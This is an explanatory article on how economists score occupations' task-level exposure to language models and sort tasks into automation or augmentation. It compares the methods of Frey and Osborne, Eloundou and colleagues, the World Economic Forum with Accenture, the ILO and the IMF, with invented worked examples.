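# Which jobs language models can automate and which they can augment: task-based estimates and the role of interpersonal and STEM skills

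## How jobs are split into tasks and scored for exposure

Economists usually estimate how language models could change work by looking at tasks. They list the tasks in an occupation, judge whether a model could do each one or speed it up, and add up the judgements into a score for the occupation. They then use employment figures to turn these scores into estimates for a whole country. Studies differ in who judges the tasks (experts, hired raters or, increasingly, the models themselves), what the judges look for and how the judgements are added up. Their results also differ, in one famous case by a factor of five.

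A task is one unit of work within an occupation, such as "review transactions". Exposure is the degree to which a model could do a task or speed it up. For example, translating a café's menu for tourists is an exposed task because a model can do it in seconds. Automation means the model does the task in place of a person, as when the owner prints a chatbot's translation and the waiter who used to translate the menu no longer does. Augmentation means a person still does the task, but faster or better with the model's help, as when the waiter starts from the model's draft and corrects the names of the dishes. A task's exposure doesn't determine which of the two will happen, and neither one determines how many waiters the café employs.

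### Why tasks and not whole jobs

*Navigating the research on AI's impact on work* (Chanoi, 2026) explains the task-based method using the example of a receptionist who greets visitors, transcribes recordings and proofreads letters. Grammar software may take over the proofreading entirely, and voice-to-text software speeds up the transcription, but neither helps with greeting visitors. Calling the whole job either "replaceable" or "safe" would therefore be wrong.

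The task-based approach comes from earlier research on computers. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) asked why the spread of computers coincided with rising demand for college graduates. Calling computers "skill-biased" named the pattern without explaining it, so they examined what computers do. They began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards. Like the loom, the computers of 2003 still followed stored instructions that specified in advance what to do in every case.

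Autor and colleagues therefore called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. They quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." A task can be easy or dull for people and still be nonroutine. In 2003, steering a car through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque were both nonroutine, though most adults manage them without effort.

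Crossing this distinction with the one between cognitive and manual work gives four cells, each with its own prediction about computers.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace much of the labour. | Forming hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing. Computers make the labour more valuable. |
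| Manual | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace much of the labour. | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks. Computers do little either way. |

The top right cell needs an argument, since it isn't obvious why a machine that cannot do legal writing should make lawyers more valuable. Autor and colleagues supply one with a production function, which in slightly changed notation reads

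Q = (L_R + C)^(1−b) × L_N^b, with b between 0 and 1.

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is nonroutine labour and C is computer capital. Because L_R and C are added together, computers can replace routine labour unit for unit, so the wage for routine work falls as computers get cheaper. One more unit of nonroutine labour adds b × ((L_R + C)/L_N)^(1−b) to output, which rises with C. In a law office, for example, cheap and comprehensive searches of the literature make an hour of legal reasoning worth more. Workers who can do both kinds of work then move towards nonroutine work.

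To test the model, the three economists attached task measures from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government handbook, to census and survey records of American workers from 1960 to 1998. They set the average for each kind of task at the 50th percentile in 1960. By 1998 the average had risen to the 62nd percentile of the 1960 distribution for nonroutine interactive tasks and to the 59th for nonroutine analytic tasks, but had fallen to the 44th for routine cognitive tasks. The shifts came mostly in industries that computerised fast. They were small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before computers had spread.

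The model accounts for about 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations whose names stayed the same, so tracking job titles alone would have missed it.

The grid is now more out of date than the method. Legal writing and medical diagnosis are in the nonroutine column because nobody could write explicit rules for them. A language model learns the patterns from examples, so the lack of explicit rules no longer prevents a machine from doing a task.

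### Two estimates of the same risk: 47% and 9%

Years before language models came into wide use, Frey and Osborne argued in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that machine learning, given enough data, could automate almost any task that didn't require perception and manipulation in messy surroundings, creative intelligence, or social intelligence. They called these three requirements "engineering bottlenecks."

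Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations from their descriptions, choosing only occupations they felt sure about. An occupation got a 1 if all its tasks looked automatable and a 0 if not. They then trained a classifier to predict these labels from nine ratings that describe bottlenecks to computerisation, including manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and persuasion. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation. Occupations above 0.7 counted as high risk and made up 47% of US employment. The study gave only a vague time horizon of "perhaps a decade or two".

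When Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations, it reproduced the labels of the other half well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The labels therefore fit the nine ratings consistently, but this test doesn't show whether they were correct. With only 70 labels, the results depend a good deal on the judgement of a few researchers.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used Frey and Osborne's probabilities but objected to giving everyone with the same job title the same one. They used an international survey of adult skills in which workers report what they do at work. For the American respondents, they estimated how the probability varies with a worker's own tasks and with characteristics such as education, income and firm size, then predicted a new probability for each person.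 Only 9% of American workers had a predicted probability of 70% or more. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9%, with Korea at 6% and Austria at 12%.

The gap between whole-occupation and task-based estimates arises because many people in jobs rated as highly automatable work with others. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of computerisation, but only 24% of them do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople were given a 92% chance, but only 4% of them work without such contact.

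The fall from 47% to 9% probably overstates the disagreement. Predictions from a regression cluster closer to the middle than the values used to fit it, and Arntz and colleagues kept the cut-off at 70%, so some of the drop would have appeared with almost any imperfect set of predictors. Both figures are also shares of people whose whole job passes a threshold, not shares of tasks. It still holds that two people with the same job title can have quite different working days. Arntz and colleagues also warned against reading "at risk" as "lost", because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch tasks, and new technology creates demand for labour elsewhere.

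### From a list of tasks to a share of working time

Frey and Osborne took their descriptions and ratings from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and most later studies have relied on it too. The current release's *Task Statements* file lists 18,838 tasks, each belonging to exactly one occupation. O*NET also has broader "work activities" that occupations share, but these are hard to score well because the same activity can be done differently in different jobs. For example, casino cage workers and online merchants both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but only the merchants do it entirely at a computer.

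The occupations follow the Standard Occupational Classification, a system of nested codes. In the Alabama Department of Labor's list, for example, 11-0000 is the code for management, and 11-1011, within it, is the code for chief executives. The database is somewhat finer than the classification (it separates accountants from auditors), so researchers average the finer entries before they add wage and employment data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses "job" for workers in one establishment who have the same or similar tasks, and "occupation" for the wider category across establishments. The database describes occupations, so it averages out the differences between individual bookkeepers.

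The file *Task Ratings* contains workers' survey ratings of tasks in 911 occupations. A task is core if at least 67% of respondents call it relevant and its mean importance is at least 3 out of 5; otherwise it is supplemental. Respondents also report how often they do each task, choosing from the seven frequencies listed in *Task Categories*, which range from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more".

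None of these ratings measures how long anything takes. Barbers rate sterilising their instruments and cutting hair as highly important, and they surely spend far more of the day on the second. This example comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, who set out to turn frequency into a work-time share, the share of an occupation's working hours that a task takes up. In principle the sum is simple:

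share of a task = (times per day × minutes each time) ÷ (the same product, added up over all tasks).

The frequency scale converts roughly to times per day, with "hourly or more" counted as seven, "several times daily" as two, "daily" as one, and rarer tasks as fractions. No public dataset records how many minutes each task takes. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses shares based on relevance and frequency alone, which in effect treats a phone call and a data analysis as equally long. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead had a language model pick the longer task in each of many pairs, then solved for durations that match those rankings and add up to a typical workday.

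Weighting tasks by working time changes which occupations look exposed. Language models could help massage therapists with treatment plans, records and referrals. These make up 44% of the occupation's tasks under the usual weights, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that they take up only 16% of its working time. Weighting by time also replaced 11 of the 25 occupations ranked most exposed, and shifted the top of the ranking away from clerical work and towards analytical work.

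### The 2023 rubric

The exposure scores behind that ranking use a method from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. Raters follow a one-page rubric, reading one task at a time and imagining a worker of average expertise doing it. The worker has a laptop, any tools the task mentions, and a language model that accepts up to 2,000 words of input and has no information from the past year.

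The rater then decides whether the model would at least halve the time the task takes at equivalent quality, meaning that the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Eloundou and colleagues call the one-half threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because raters find it easy to apply, and set it fairly high because they expected real savings to be smaller than the estimates.

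Raters label a task E1, direct exposure, if the model alone passes the test. Examples include writing, editing, translating and summarising text of moderate length. They label it E2 if the model alone fails but they can easily imagine software built on it that would pass, as with searching an organisation's own documents. Tasks that need the model to handle images get a separate label, E3, which the analysis merges with E2. All other tasks are E0, no exposure. The instructions also assign E0 to any task that requires a high degree of human interaction, so the low exposure of face-to-face work is partly an assumption rather than a finding.

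An occupation's score is a weighted average over its tasks, and Eloundou and colleagues report three versions of it. The lowest, α, counts only E1. The middle version, β, counts E1 in full and E2 at one half, on the reasoning that extra software takes extra investment. The highest, ζ, counts both in full. The one-half weight is a convention, since, as Mouchel and colleagues point out, no data can settle how much weight to give software that hasn't been built.

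An invented occupation shows how the arithmetic goes. An assistant at a letting agency has five tasks and works eight hours a day.

| Task | Type | Label | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write emails and letters to tenants | Core | E1 | 60 |
| Look up answers in the agency's own records | Core | E2 | 60 |
| Show flats to visitors | Core | E0 | 300 |
| Translate notices | Supplemental | E1 | 20 |
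| Copy details from scanned forms into a file | Supplemental | E3, merged with E2 | 40 |

For most purposes Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. The weights are then 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 8. The E1 tasks carry 3 of the 8, so α is 3/8, or 0.38. The tasks under E2 and E3 carry another 3, so β is (3 + 1.5)/8, or 0.56, and ζ is 6/8, or 0.75. Other weights give other scores:

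| Weights | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks count double | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| All tasks count the same | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Minutes a day | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

If core tasks count double, more than half of the assistant's job is exposed under β and ζ, and less than half under α. If tasks are weighted by the minutes they take, less than half of the job is exposed under every version, because showing flats takes five of the eight hours.

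### Who did the rating, and what came out

Eloundou and colleagues labelled many of the tasks and activities themselves, and hired annotators who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. The researchers also had an early version of GPT-4 label every task using a slightly adapted rubric. The human raters knew the models well but came from few occupations, so they often judged work they had never done.

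People and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of tasks under α, but chance alone would produce agreement on about three quarters, since both gave the label E1 to about 15% of tasks. The correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.22. Under ζ they agreed on 82% of tasks, where chance would give about half, and the correlation was 0.65. Beyond chance, then, the raters agreed fairly well on which tasks a model could affect in some way, but much less on which tasks it could speed up on its own. They most often had difficulty with tasks where using a model would require several people to change their habits, as in meetings, or where rules and norms call for human judgement, as in counselling.

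About 15% of all tasks in the US economy pass the test with the model alone. When additional software counts in full, the share rises to 47% by the human labels and 56% by the GPT-4 labels. Under β, around 80% of workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. That 19% depends heavily on the half weight. By the human labels, the share is about 3% under α and 49% under ζ.

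Exposure tends to rise with pay, whereas Frey and Osborne found higher risk in low-wage occupations. In occupations that need little or no preparation, such as dishwashing, no workers have more than half their tasks exposed under β, compared with 34.5% of workers in occupations that typically need a bachelor's degree. Under α, human raters gave interpreters and translators the highest exposure, at 76.5% of tasks. Thirty-four occupations, including stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics, have no exposed tasks on any measure. Under ζ, human raters found 15 occupations fully exposed, while GPT-4 found 86.

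These scores reflect the language models of early 2023. The raters had in mind systems of the GPT-3.5 generation, and the rubric's examples of software still to be built include tools that summarise documents longer than 2,000 words or fetch current facts from the internet. Ordinary chatbots now do both, so under the rubric a number of E2 tasks have moved to E1. Economists still use the 2023 scores in employment studies of 2026, as Mouchel and colleagues note, although newer ratings exist, including their own.

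Exposure, as Eloundou and colleagues define it, does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them. This limit is harder to fix than the age of the scores because it is part of the definition. One of the rubric's examples is an allergist who prescribes medication. According to the rubric, the task is labelled E2 because a model could suggest diagnoses and write the prescriptions and case notes, but a human still has to make the final decision. A task that software could complete without supervision would get the same label and add just as much to its occupation's score. Telling the two apart requires a further judgement about each task, which the World Economic Forum has tried to make.

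## How the World Economic Forum sorted tasks into automation and augmentation

In September 2023 the World Economic Forum and the consulting firm Accenture published *Jobs of Tomorrow*, a white paper that sorts the tasks in O\*NET by how a language model would affect them. *Jobs of Tomorrow* concludes that models will mostly automate routine work with little personal contact, and augment work that calls for complex problem solving.

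The World Economic Forum and Accenture sorted tasks by how much they need a person, whereas Eloundou and colleagues assessed whether a model would save time on them. The Forum and Accenture rated some tasks as having high potential for automation and others as having high potential for augmentation. A third class has low potential, meaning that people would continue to do these tasks much as they do now. The fourth class contains tasks that make little use of language, which the Forum expects language models not to affect.

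### Four yes-or-no questions

The World Economic Forum first assessed whether a task makes intensive use of language, which here includes mathematics and computer code. For tasks that do, it then assessed whether they require live exchange with another person, face to face or remotely; whether they are non-routine or ill-defined, so that someone has to work through complex and unstructured information; and whether law, ethics or social convention requires a person's involvement, for instance because somebody must answer for a financial or medical risk.

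Every question gets two answers, one from people and one from GPT-4, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. A task counts as non-language only if both answers to the language test are no. For all other tasks, the Forum adds the six answers to the remaining three questions. A sum of 0 means high potential for automation, 1 or 2 means high potential for augmentation, and 3 or more means low potential.

The scores below for three tasks are invented, but they lead to the labels the Forum gives to this kind of work. The first number in each pair is the human answer and the second is GPT-4's.

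| Task | Live exchange | Non-routine | Person required | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check records against a database | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | Automation |
| Word the questions of a survey | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2 | Augmentation |
| Negotiate a contract | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 5 | Low potential |

*Automation or augmentation?*, the World Economic Forum's article about the white paper, gives the example of a survey, which software could largely run, though wording the questions still needs a person's attention and approval.

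One answer can change a task's label. If GPT-4 marks the record check as a matter of financial responsibility, the sum rises to 1 and the task moves from automation to augmentation. If the survey questions touch on an ethical matter and one answer changes as a result, the survey task's sum rises from 2 to 3 and it drops to low potential, although a model can still suggest questions just as well.

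If people and GPT-4 agree on every question, the sum is always even and the rule is simpler. Tasks with no yes answers are classed as automation, those with one as augmentation, and those with two or three as low potential. The Forum's diagram of the method shows only this simpler version. It also misstates the third question as one about validating outputs with "small and medium-sized enterprises", presumably a wrong expansion of "SME", which can also stand for "subject-matter expert".

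Where the answers differ, a single yes from either side rules out automation. Only one of the 64 possible combinations of six yes-or-no answers leads to automation, while 21 lead to augmentation and 42 to low potential. These counts don't predict how many tasks get each label, because real answers aren't random.

The two sets of answers are also not fully independent. The researchers gave GPT-4 examples they had tagged by hand, then retrained it on the tags it got wrong. This trained it to match their tagging, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that the tags are right.

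The World Economic Forum settled remaining disagreements in favour of the lower impact, to be conservative. It is unclear how this tie-break fits with the addition, which already assigns a label to every mixture of answers. The tie-break would also affect the labels unequally, because automation can only lose tasks, while augmentation loses some to low potential but gains others from automation. The language test instead favours inclusion, since one yes is enough to keep a task in.

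### From 19,265 tasks to 1,435

The Forum and Accenture started with 19,265 tasks in 867 occupations. Of these, 9,934 passed the language test, and 4,646 of those have high potential for either automation or augmentation. Of the 4,646, 3,211 appear to be augmentation tasks and 1,435 automation tasks. Their diagram lists the two numbers in that order under the heading "augmentable and automatable tasks". The scoring rule also suggests that augmentation is the larger group, because a task needs six "no" answers to qualify for automation.

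| Label | Tasks | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Non-language | 9,331 | 48% |
| Low potential | 5,288 | 27% |
| High potential for augmentation | 3,211 | 17% |
| High potential for automation | 1,435 | 7% |

More than half of the language tasks therefore have low potential, and augmentable tasks outnumber automatable ones by more than two to one.

To get from tasks to occupations, the researchers converted O\*NET's frequency ratings into shares of working time totaling 100% for each occupation. Their percentages of "work time" are therefore based on how often tasks are done, and they describe no measure of how long each task takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later set out to correct this weakness.

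### Which occupations came out on top

The activities with the highest potential for automation include clerical work, designing databases, analysing data to improve operations and documenting technical designs. Those with the highest potential for augmentation include evaluating staff, preparing instructional materials and weighing a patient's treatment options. Negotiating contracts, advocating for people's needs and directing scientific work have low potential for either.

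The Forum ranked occupations by the share of working time that falls under each label. These are the top four on each list:

| Automation | Augmentation | Low potential |
|---|---|---|
| Credit authorisers, checkers and clerks, 81% | Insurance underwriters, 100% | Educational, guidance and career counsellors, 84% |
| Management analysts, 70% | Bioengineers and biomedical engineers, 84% | Clergy, 84% |
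| Telemarketers, 68% | Mathematicians, 80% | Paralegals and legal assistants, 83% |
| Statistical assistants, 61% | Editors, 72% | Home health aides, 75% |

Bank tellers (60%) are further down the automation list, along with many kinds of clerk, such as file clerks, typists and bookkeeping clerks. Community, social service and healthcare occupations make up ten of the fifteen on the low-potential list. Some occupations, including dishwashers and slaughterers, have no language tasks.

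The World Economic Forum later summed up the results for businesses in a toolkit, *Jobs of Tomorrow Large Language Models and Jobs* (December 2023). Automation is highest in routine, repetitive work that needs little interpersonal communication, while augmentation is highest in work that needs critical thinking and complex problem solving, especially in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

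Only six of the top fifteen occupations on the augmentation list are clearly STEM: bioengineers, mathematicians, statisticians, operations research analysts, database architects and database administrators. The other nine include editors, graphic designers, interpreters, medical transcriptionists and several kinds of appraiser. The toolkit also mentions a second group of augmentable jobs, those that need a person to validate something, such as assessors and screeners. The World Economic Forum's (2023) press release omits this group and names engineering, mathematics and scientific analysis.

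The white paper compares two occupations in more detail. The activities in this table are the Forum's examples for each label.

| | Software developers | Human resources managers |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 28.7% of time: analysing data to improve operations, analysing how systems perform | 16.1% of time: working out what resources projects need, managing budgets |
| Augmentation | 43.2%: preparing instructional materials, evaluating products or technologies | 22.2%: explaining regulations and policies, training others in procedures |
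| Low potential | 28%: coordinating with others to solve problems, communicating about business strategy | 61.7%: interviewing people, coordinating group or public activities |

Language models could thus change about 72% of a software developer's working time and 38% of a human resources manager's. Writing code is not among the paper's examples for developers, although elsewhere in the paper the Forum expects developers to use models to generate standard blocks of code.

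The Forum's paper associates personal interaction with augmentation in some passages and with low potential in others. The managers' column helps explain this apparent contradiction, since both can be true under the scoring rule. If both answers agree that a task involves live exchange and every other answer is no, the sum is 2 and the task is augmentable, which would fit training others. Interviewing people has low potential, so it must have received at least one more yes, perhaps because an interviewer must interpret unstructured answers.

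### How much of the result the rule decides

The Forum's description of automatable tasks is true by definition. A task counts as automatable only if its sum is 0, which means that both people and GPT-4 marked it as routine and as involving no live exchange. An interpersonal or non-routine task therefore could not be classed as automatable, even if a language model could do it.

The result for augmentation follows less strictly, because an augmentable task can get its one or two yeses from any of the three questions. But when a mathematician works alone on a problem that no law requires a person to solve, only the non-routine question can get a yes. The task is augmentable if it is hard enough to count as non-routine, so the three questions made solitary analytical jobs likely to rank high for augmentation.

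The rule doesn't determine how much of a job consists of language tasks or how many of those tasks meet each criterion. The figures of 81% for credit clerks and 28.7% for software developers are therefore empirical results, though they rest on the raters' judgement.

The questions don't cover whether a model can do the task well or how much time it would save. A language task gets the automation label when the raters find no reason to keep a person on it, even if no one has tested a model on it.

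A more serious problem with the low-potential label is that every reason to involve a person counts against augmentation as well as automation. For example, writing up a difficult diagnosis is non-routine and carries medical responsibility. If people and GPT-4 agree on this, the sum is at least 4 and the potential is low. Yet a model could augment the doctor's work by drafting the text or suggesting conditions to rule out, and the doctor would still decide. Responsibility is a good reason for a person to stay in charge, but it isn't clear why it should make a model less useful to that person.

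The rule makes explicit the assumptions that other raters leave to intuition. Its question about law and convention also stays useful as models improve, because a better model doesn't change who has to sign a document. The question about whether a task is non-routine becomes less useful. It comes from a distinction drawn by Autor and colleagues, which language models had already weakened by 2023. In *The age of co-intelligence* (2026), Accenture itself now describes models that "can reason, generalize and solve novel problems". If that is right, a task no longer needs a person just because it is non-routine. Tasks labelled as augmentation only because of this question would then move to automation, probably including many of the mathematicians' tasks.

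### Results that don't fit the rule

Some occupations are not where a literal reading of the rule would put them. Management analysts, a category that includes management consultants, rank second for automation at 70%. O\*NET OnLine's *Management Analysts* gives an importance rating of 87 to two of their core tasks, gathering and organising information on problems and conferring with staff to make sure that new systems work. Cleveland State Community College's *Management Analyst* also lists interviewing personnel, observing them on site and developing solutions from the data.

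Conferring and interviewing are live exchanges, so they can't be automatable. Most of the 70% must then come from collecting data, analysing it and writing up the findings, which means people and GPT-4 must both have judged much of consultants' analysis to be routine and well defined. Some of it may be, but it's hard to see why a consultant's analysis of how an office works should be routine when an underwriter's assessment of an applicant is not.

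The Forum's article *Automation or augmentation?* leaves management analysts out of this result. It describes telemarketers as the next jobs on the list after credit clerks, although management analysts come between them. In a statement to a US Senate forum on AI and the workforce, Accenture (2023) included the analysts but replaced "credit clerks" with "office clerks", a far broader term.

The result for telemarketers is even stranger. They spend their days talking to people by telephone, and the Forum's criterion includes live exchange at a distance, yet 68% of their time is supposedly automatable. Bank tellers and receptionists also deal with the public and rank high for automation. These jobs contradict the Forum's description of automatable work as low in interpersonal communication, unless the raters interpreted the criterion differently from its wording in the appendix.

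In Accenture's *A new era of generative AI for everyone*, published earlier in 2023, analysts split a customer service job into 13 tasks. They judged that people would keep four, models could fully automate four and models could help with five. They also expected new tasks to appear. One of the tasks they judged fully automatable is gathering, classifying and summarising customers' reasons for getting in touch. This often happens in conversation, but the customer may not mind whether the other party is human. The example hints that the raters may have asked whether an exchange *needs* a person at both ends, which would explain the rating for telemarketers. The label would then depend on a guess about what customers will accept, not on whether the task happens live.

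Paralegals are the odd case at the other end, with 83% of their time spent on low-potential tasks, even though hardly any job consists more completely of reading and writing. O\*NET OnLine's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* lists preparing affidavits and correspondence, and preparing, editing or reviewing legal documents. The site's *Occupation keyword search* adds drafting wills and contracts and analysing statutes and decisions. The rating probably has the same cause as the problem with the doctor's diagnosis. Legal documents can be complex and they carry legal risk, so these tasks get a yes on two questions and fall into the lowest class. Legal secretaries, by comparison, are 54% automatable.

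For a paralegal, "low potential" probably means that a lawyer will want a person to take care of the document, so the rating is poor evidence that a model can't help write it.

### The comparison with employers' forecasts

The white paper also compares the scores with employers' expectations in the Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023*. The report's survey covered 803 companies, according to *One in four jobs likely to change in next five years* (Warner, 2023). To make the comparison, the Forum mapped its detailed occupations to the survey's broader job categories.

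| Job category | Time on high-potential tasks | Expected change in employment over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers and related clerks | 87% automation | −41% |
| Data entry clerks | 58% automation | −36% |
| Administrative and executive secretaries | 69% automation | −34% |
| Database and network professionals | 83% augmentation | +14% |
| Data analysts and scientists | 84% augmentation | +31% |
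| AI and machine learning specialists | 75% augmentation | +39% |

Employers expected every highly automatable category to shrink except securities and finance dealers and brokers. They expected most highly augmentable categories to grow, though with wide variation, and low-potential categories to average close to zero growth.

Some of the percentages don't match the rest of the paper. Bank tellers and related clerks are at 87%, but the most automatable detailed occupation is at 81% and tellers are at 60%, so no average of detailed occupations can produce the 87%. The Forum labels the figures as recalculated but doesn't explain the calculation. Data entry clerks also appear both among the most automatable jobs and as an example of a highly augmentable job with poor prospects.

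Even if the numbers were consistent, the comparison would be between two forecasts. Three quarters of employers in 2023 planned to adopt AI, and they had read the same news about it as the raters, so the overlap may not be the sign of fundamental shifts that the Forum takes it for. The employers' expectations also covered much more than language models, since the Forum attributes the expected changes to technology, the green transition and the geoeconomic outlook together.

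The pattern also doesn't show that augmentation creates jobs, although the Forum suggests it could "fuel significant job growth". Employers may well expect to hire more AI specialists because they want to build and run AI systems. That demand would exist whether or not language models made each specialist more productive.

The Forum similarly infers from its industry figures that models will change the nature of work without necessarily reducing the number of jobs. Industries with high potential for automation, such as financial services and insurance, also tend to have high potential for augmentation. But both labels apply only to language tasks, so an industry full of documents and spreadsheets will tend to score high on both, and those scores are little help in predicting whether it will employ fewer people.

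### Where the 40% of working hours comes from

In the December toolkit, the World Economic Forum credits the September paper with the finding that language models could transform over 40% of working hours. The text of the September paper gives totals for functions such as finance (70% of working time) and information technology (73%), but none for the whole economy. Accenture's earlier report does have a figure of 40%. Accenture estimated that language tasks take up 62% of working time in the United States and that 65% of this time has high potential for automation or augmentation, which works out to 40% of all working time.

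Accenture's researchers reached the 62% figure by picking out 200 language tasks by hand from a list of 332. The September paper repeats that figure, although it tagged 19,265 tasks itself and found that 52% involved language. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the 62% is a share of hours and the 52% is a share of tasks.

Accenture's earlier estimate put 31% of working hours under automation and only 9% under augmentation, while in the September paper augmentable tasks outnumber automatable ones. A share of hours can differ from a share of tasks, but Accenture also defined automation more loosely. It counted a task as automatable if a model could transform it with "reduced involvement" from a worker, whereas the Forum's label implies that people stop doing the task.

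Accenture kept the looser definition in 2024 but replaced manual selection with a mix of human and machine tagging. Using this method, Shook and Daugherty estimated in *Work, workforce, workers* that 44% of American working hours were in scope for automation or augmentation. That total had barely changed in a year, but automation's share of it had fallen from more than three quarters to about half.

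## How the answer changes with the method

The Forum separates automation from augmentation with yes-or-no questions. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, instead looks at how evenly a model could take over the tasks in an occupation, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) looks at working conditions and training. All three methods rate much clerical work as open to automation, but they give very different results for jobs such as paralegal. The scores also depend on who does the rating and when.

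### The ILO's mean and spread

In 2023 Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond of the ILO had GPT-4 score each task in the international classification of occupations from 0, if generative AI couldn't automate it, to 1, if generative AI could do it without a person. For each occupation they then calculated the mean score and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores were. They classed occupations with a high mean and a small deviation as having potential for automation, and those with a low mean and a large deviation as having potential for augmentation, because a model could take over some tasks and leave the worker the rest. They called the occupations in between "the big unknown".

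*Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) replaced these labels with four "gradients" of exposure. In the table, μ is an occupation's mean and σ is its standard deviation.

| Class | Condition |
|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | μ at least 0.6, and μ − σ at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 3 | μ from 0.5 to below 0.6 |
| Gradient 2 | μ from 0.4 to below 0.5, and μ + σ at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 1 | μ below 0.4, and μ + σ at least 0.5 |
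| Minimal exposure | μ + σ above 0.4 but below 0.5 |
| Not exposed | all other occupations |

Gradient 4 roughly corresponds to the old automation label and Gradient 1 to augmentation. The cut-offs leave a gap, because an occupation with a mean of 0.65 and a deviation of 0.20 meets none of the first five conditions. Taken literally, they would classify it as "not exposed", but it presumably belongs in Gradient 3.

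Suppose raters score the invented letting-agency assistant's tasks at 0.6 for writing to tenants, 0.6 for looking up records, 0.7 for translating notices, 0.7 for copying details from scanned forms and 0.1 for showing flats. The mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation 0.22, which puts the job in Gradient 3. If a colleague takes over the showings, the mean of the other four tasks is 0.65 and the standard deviation 0.05, which moves the job to Gradient 4 although no model has improved. Showing flats also counts for just a fifth of the five-task mean, even if it fills five of the day's eight hours, because the ILO's source has no information on how often people do each task.

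The ILO uses "augmentation" in an unusual sense, closer to partial automation, because it doesn't assess whether a model would help a person with a given task. If every task in an occupation scored 0.45, the deviation among its scores would be zero and the occupation would have "minimal exposure", even if its workers used a model all day.

Of the occupations that Gmyrek and colleagues scored, 112 fall into one of the gradients. Only 13 are in Gradient 4, and most of those are clerical jobs, such as data entry clerk, typist and bookkeeping clerk.

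### The IMF's discount for complementarity

In *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (2023), IMF researchers Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues argue that an occupation's tasks alone are too narrow a basis for predicting whether AI will replace it. For example, people may refuse to let software fly a plane unsupervised even if it can. They therefore estimate each occupation's exposure to AI, then reduce it according to the occupation's complementarity, meaning the features that make augmentation more likely than automation.

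They take exposure from an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, which covers AI in general and starts from abilities instead of tasks. It links 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension, to ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition. Members of the public rated how closely each pair is related. An occupation's exposure is

exposure = Σ(A × L × I) ÷ Σ(L × I),

where A is the exposure of an ability, L is how common the ability is in the occupation, I is how important it is there, and Σ means adding up over all 52 abilities.

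To measure complementarity (θ), Pizzinelli and colleagues chose 11 of the 57 "work contexts" in O\*NET and added its "job zones", which group occupations by the education, training and experience they require. The last column has invented scores for the letting assistant.

| Component | What goes into it | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussions, public speaking | 70 |
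| Responsibility | For outcomes, for other people's health and safety | 30 |
| Physical conditions | Outdoor work, closeness to other people | 50 |
| Criticality | Consequence of errors, freedom to decide, frequency of decisions | 50 |
| Routine | Lack of existing automation, unstructured work | 60 |
| Skills | Job zone from 1 to 5, multiplied by 20 | 40 |

The mean of the six components is 50, and dividing by 100 gives a θ of 0.50. The formula for adjusted exposure is

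adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − θ_min)).

Here θ_min is 0.31, the lowest value for any occupation, which is that of hand cutters and trimmers. If the assistant's exposure is 0.80, the adjusted figure is 0.80 × (1 − 0.19), or about 0.65. If assistants in the agency's trade came to need much longer training, and the job moved from zone 2 to zone 4, θ would rise to 0.57 and adjusted exposure would fall to 0.59, even though the tasks were the same.

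The median θ is 0.58 and the highest, for oral surgeons, is 0.78, so the discount is 27% at the median and 47% at most. Pizzinelli and colleagues also propose multiplying the discount by a weight between 0 and 1, which could fall over time if people come to trust AI with more decisions. With a weight of one half, the assistant's adjusted exposure in the original job is 0.72 instead of 0.65.

Pizzinelli and colleagues also sort occupations into four groups by whether their exposure and θ are above or below the median. Lawyers and telemarketers have similar exposure, but lawyers have high complementarity and telemarketers very little. In slides on a 2024 study by Cazzaniga and colleagues, the IMF describes judges as exposed but shielded, and clerical workers as exposed with little shielding and so at higher risk of displacement.

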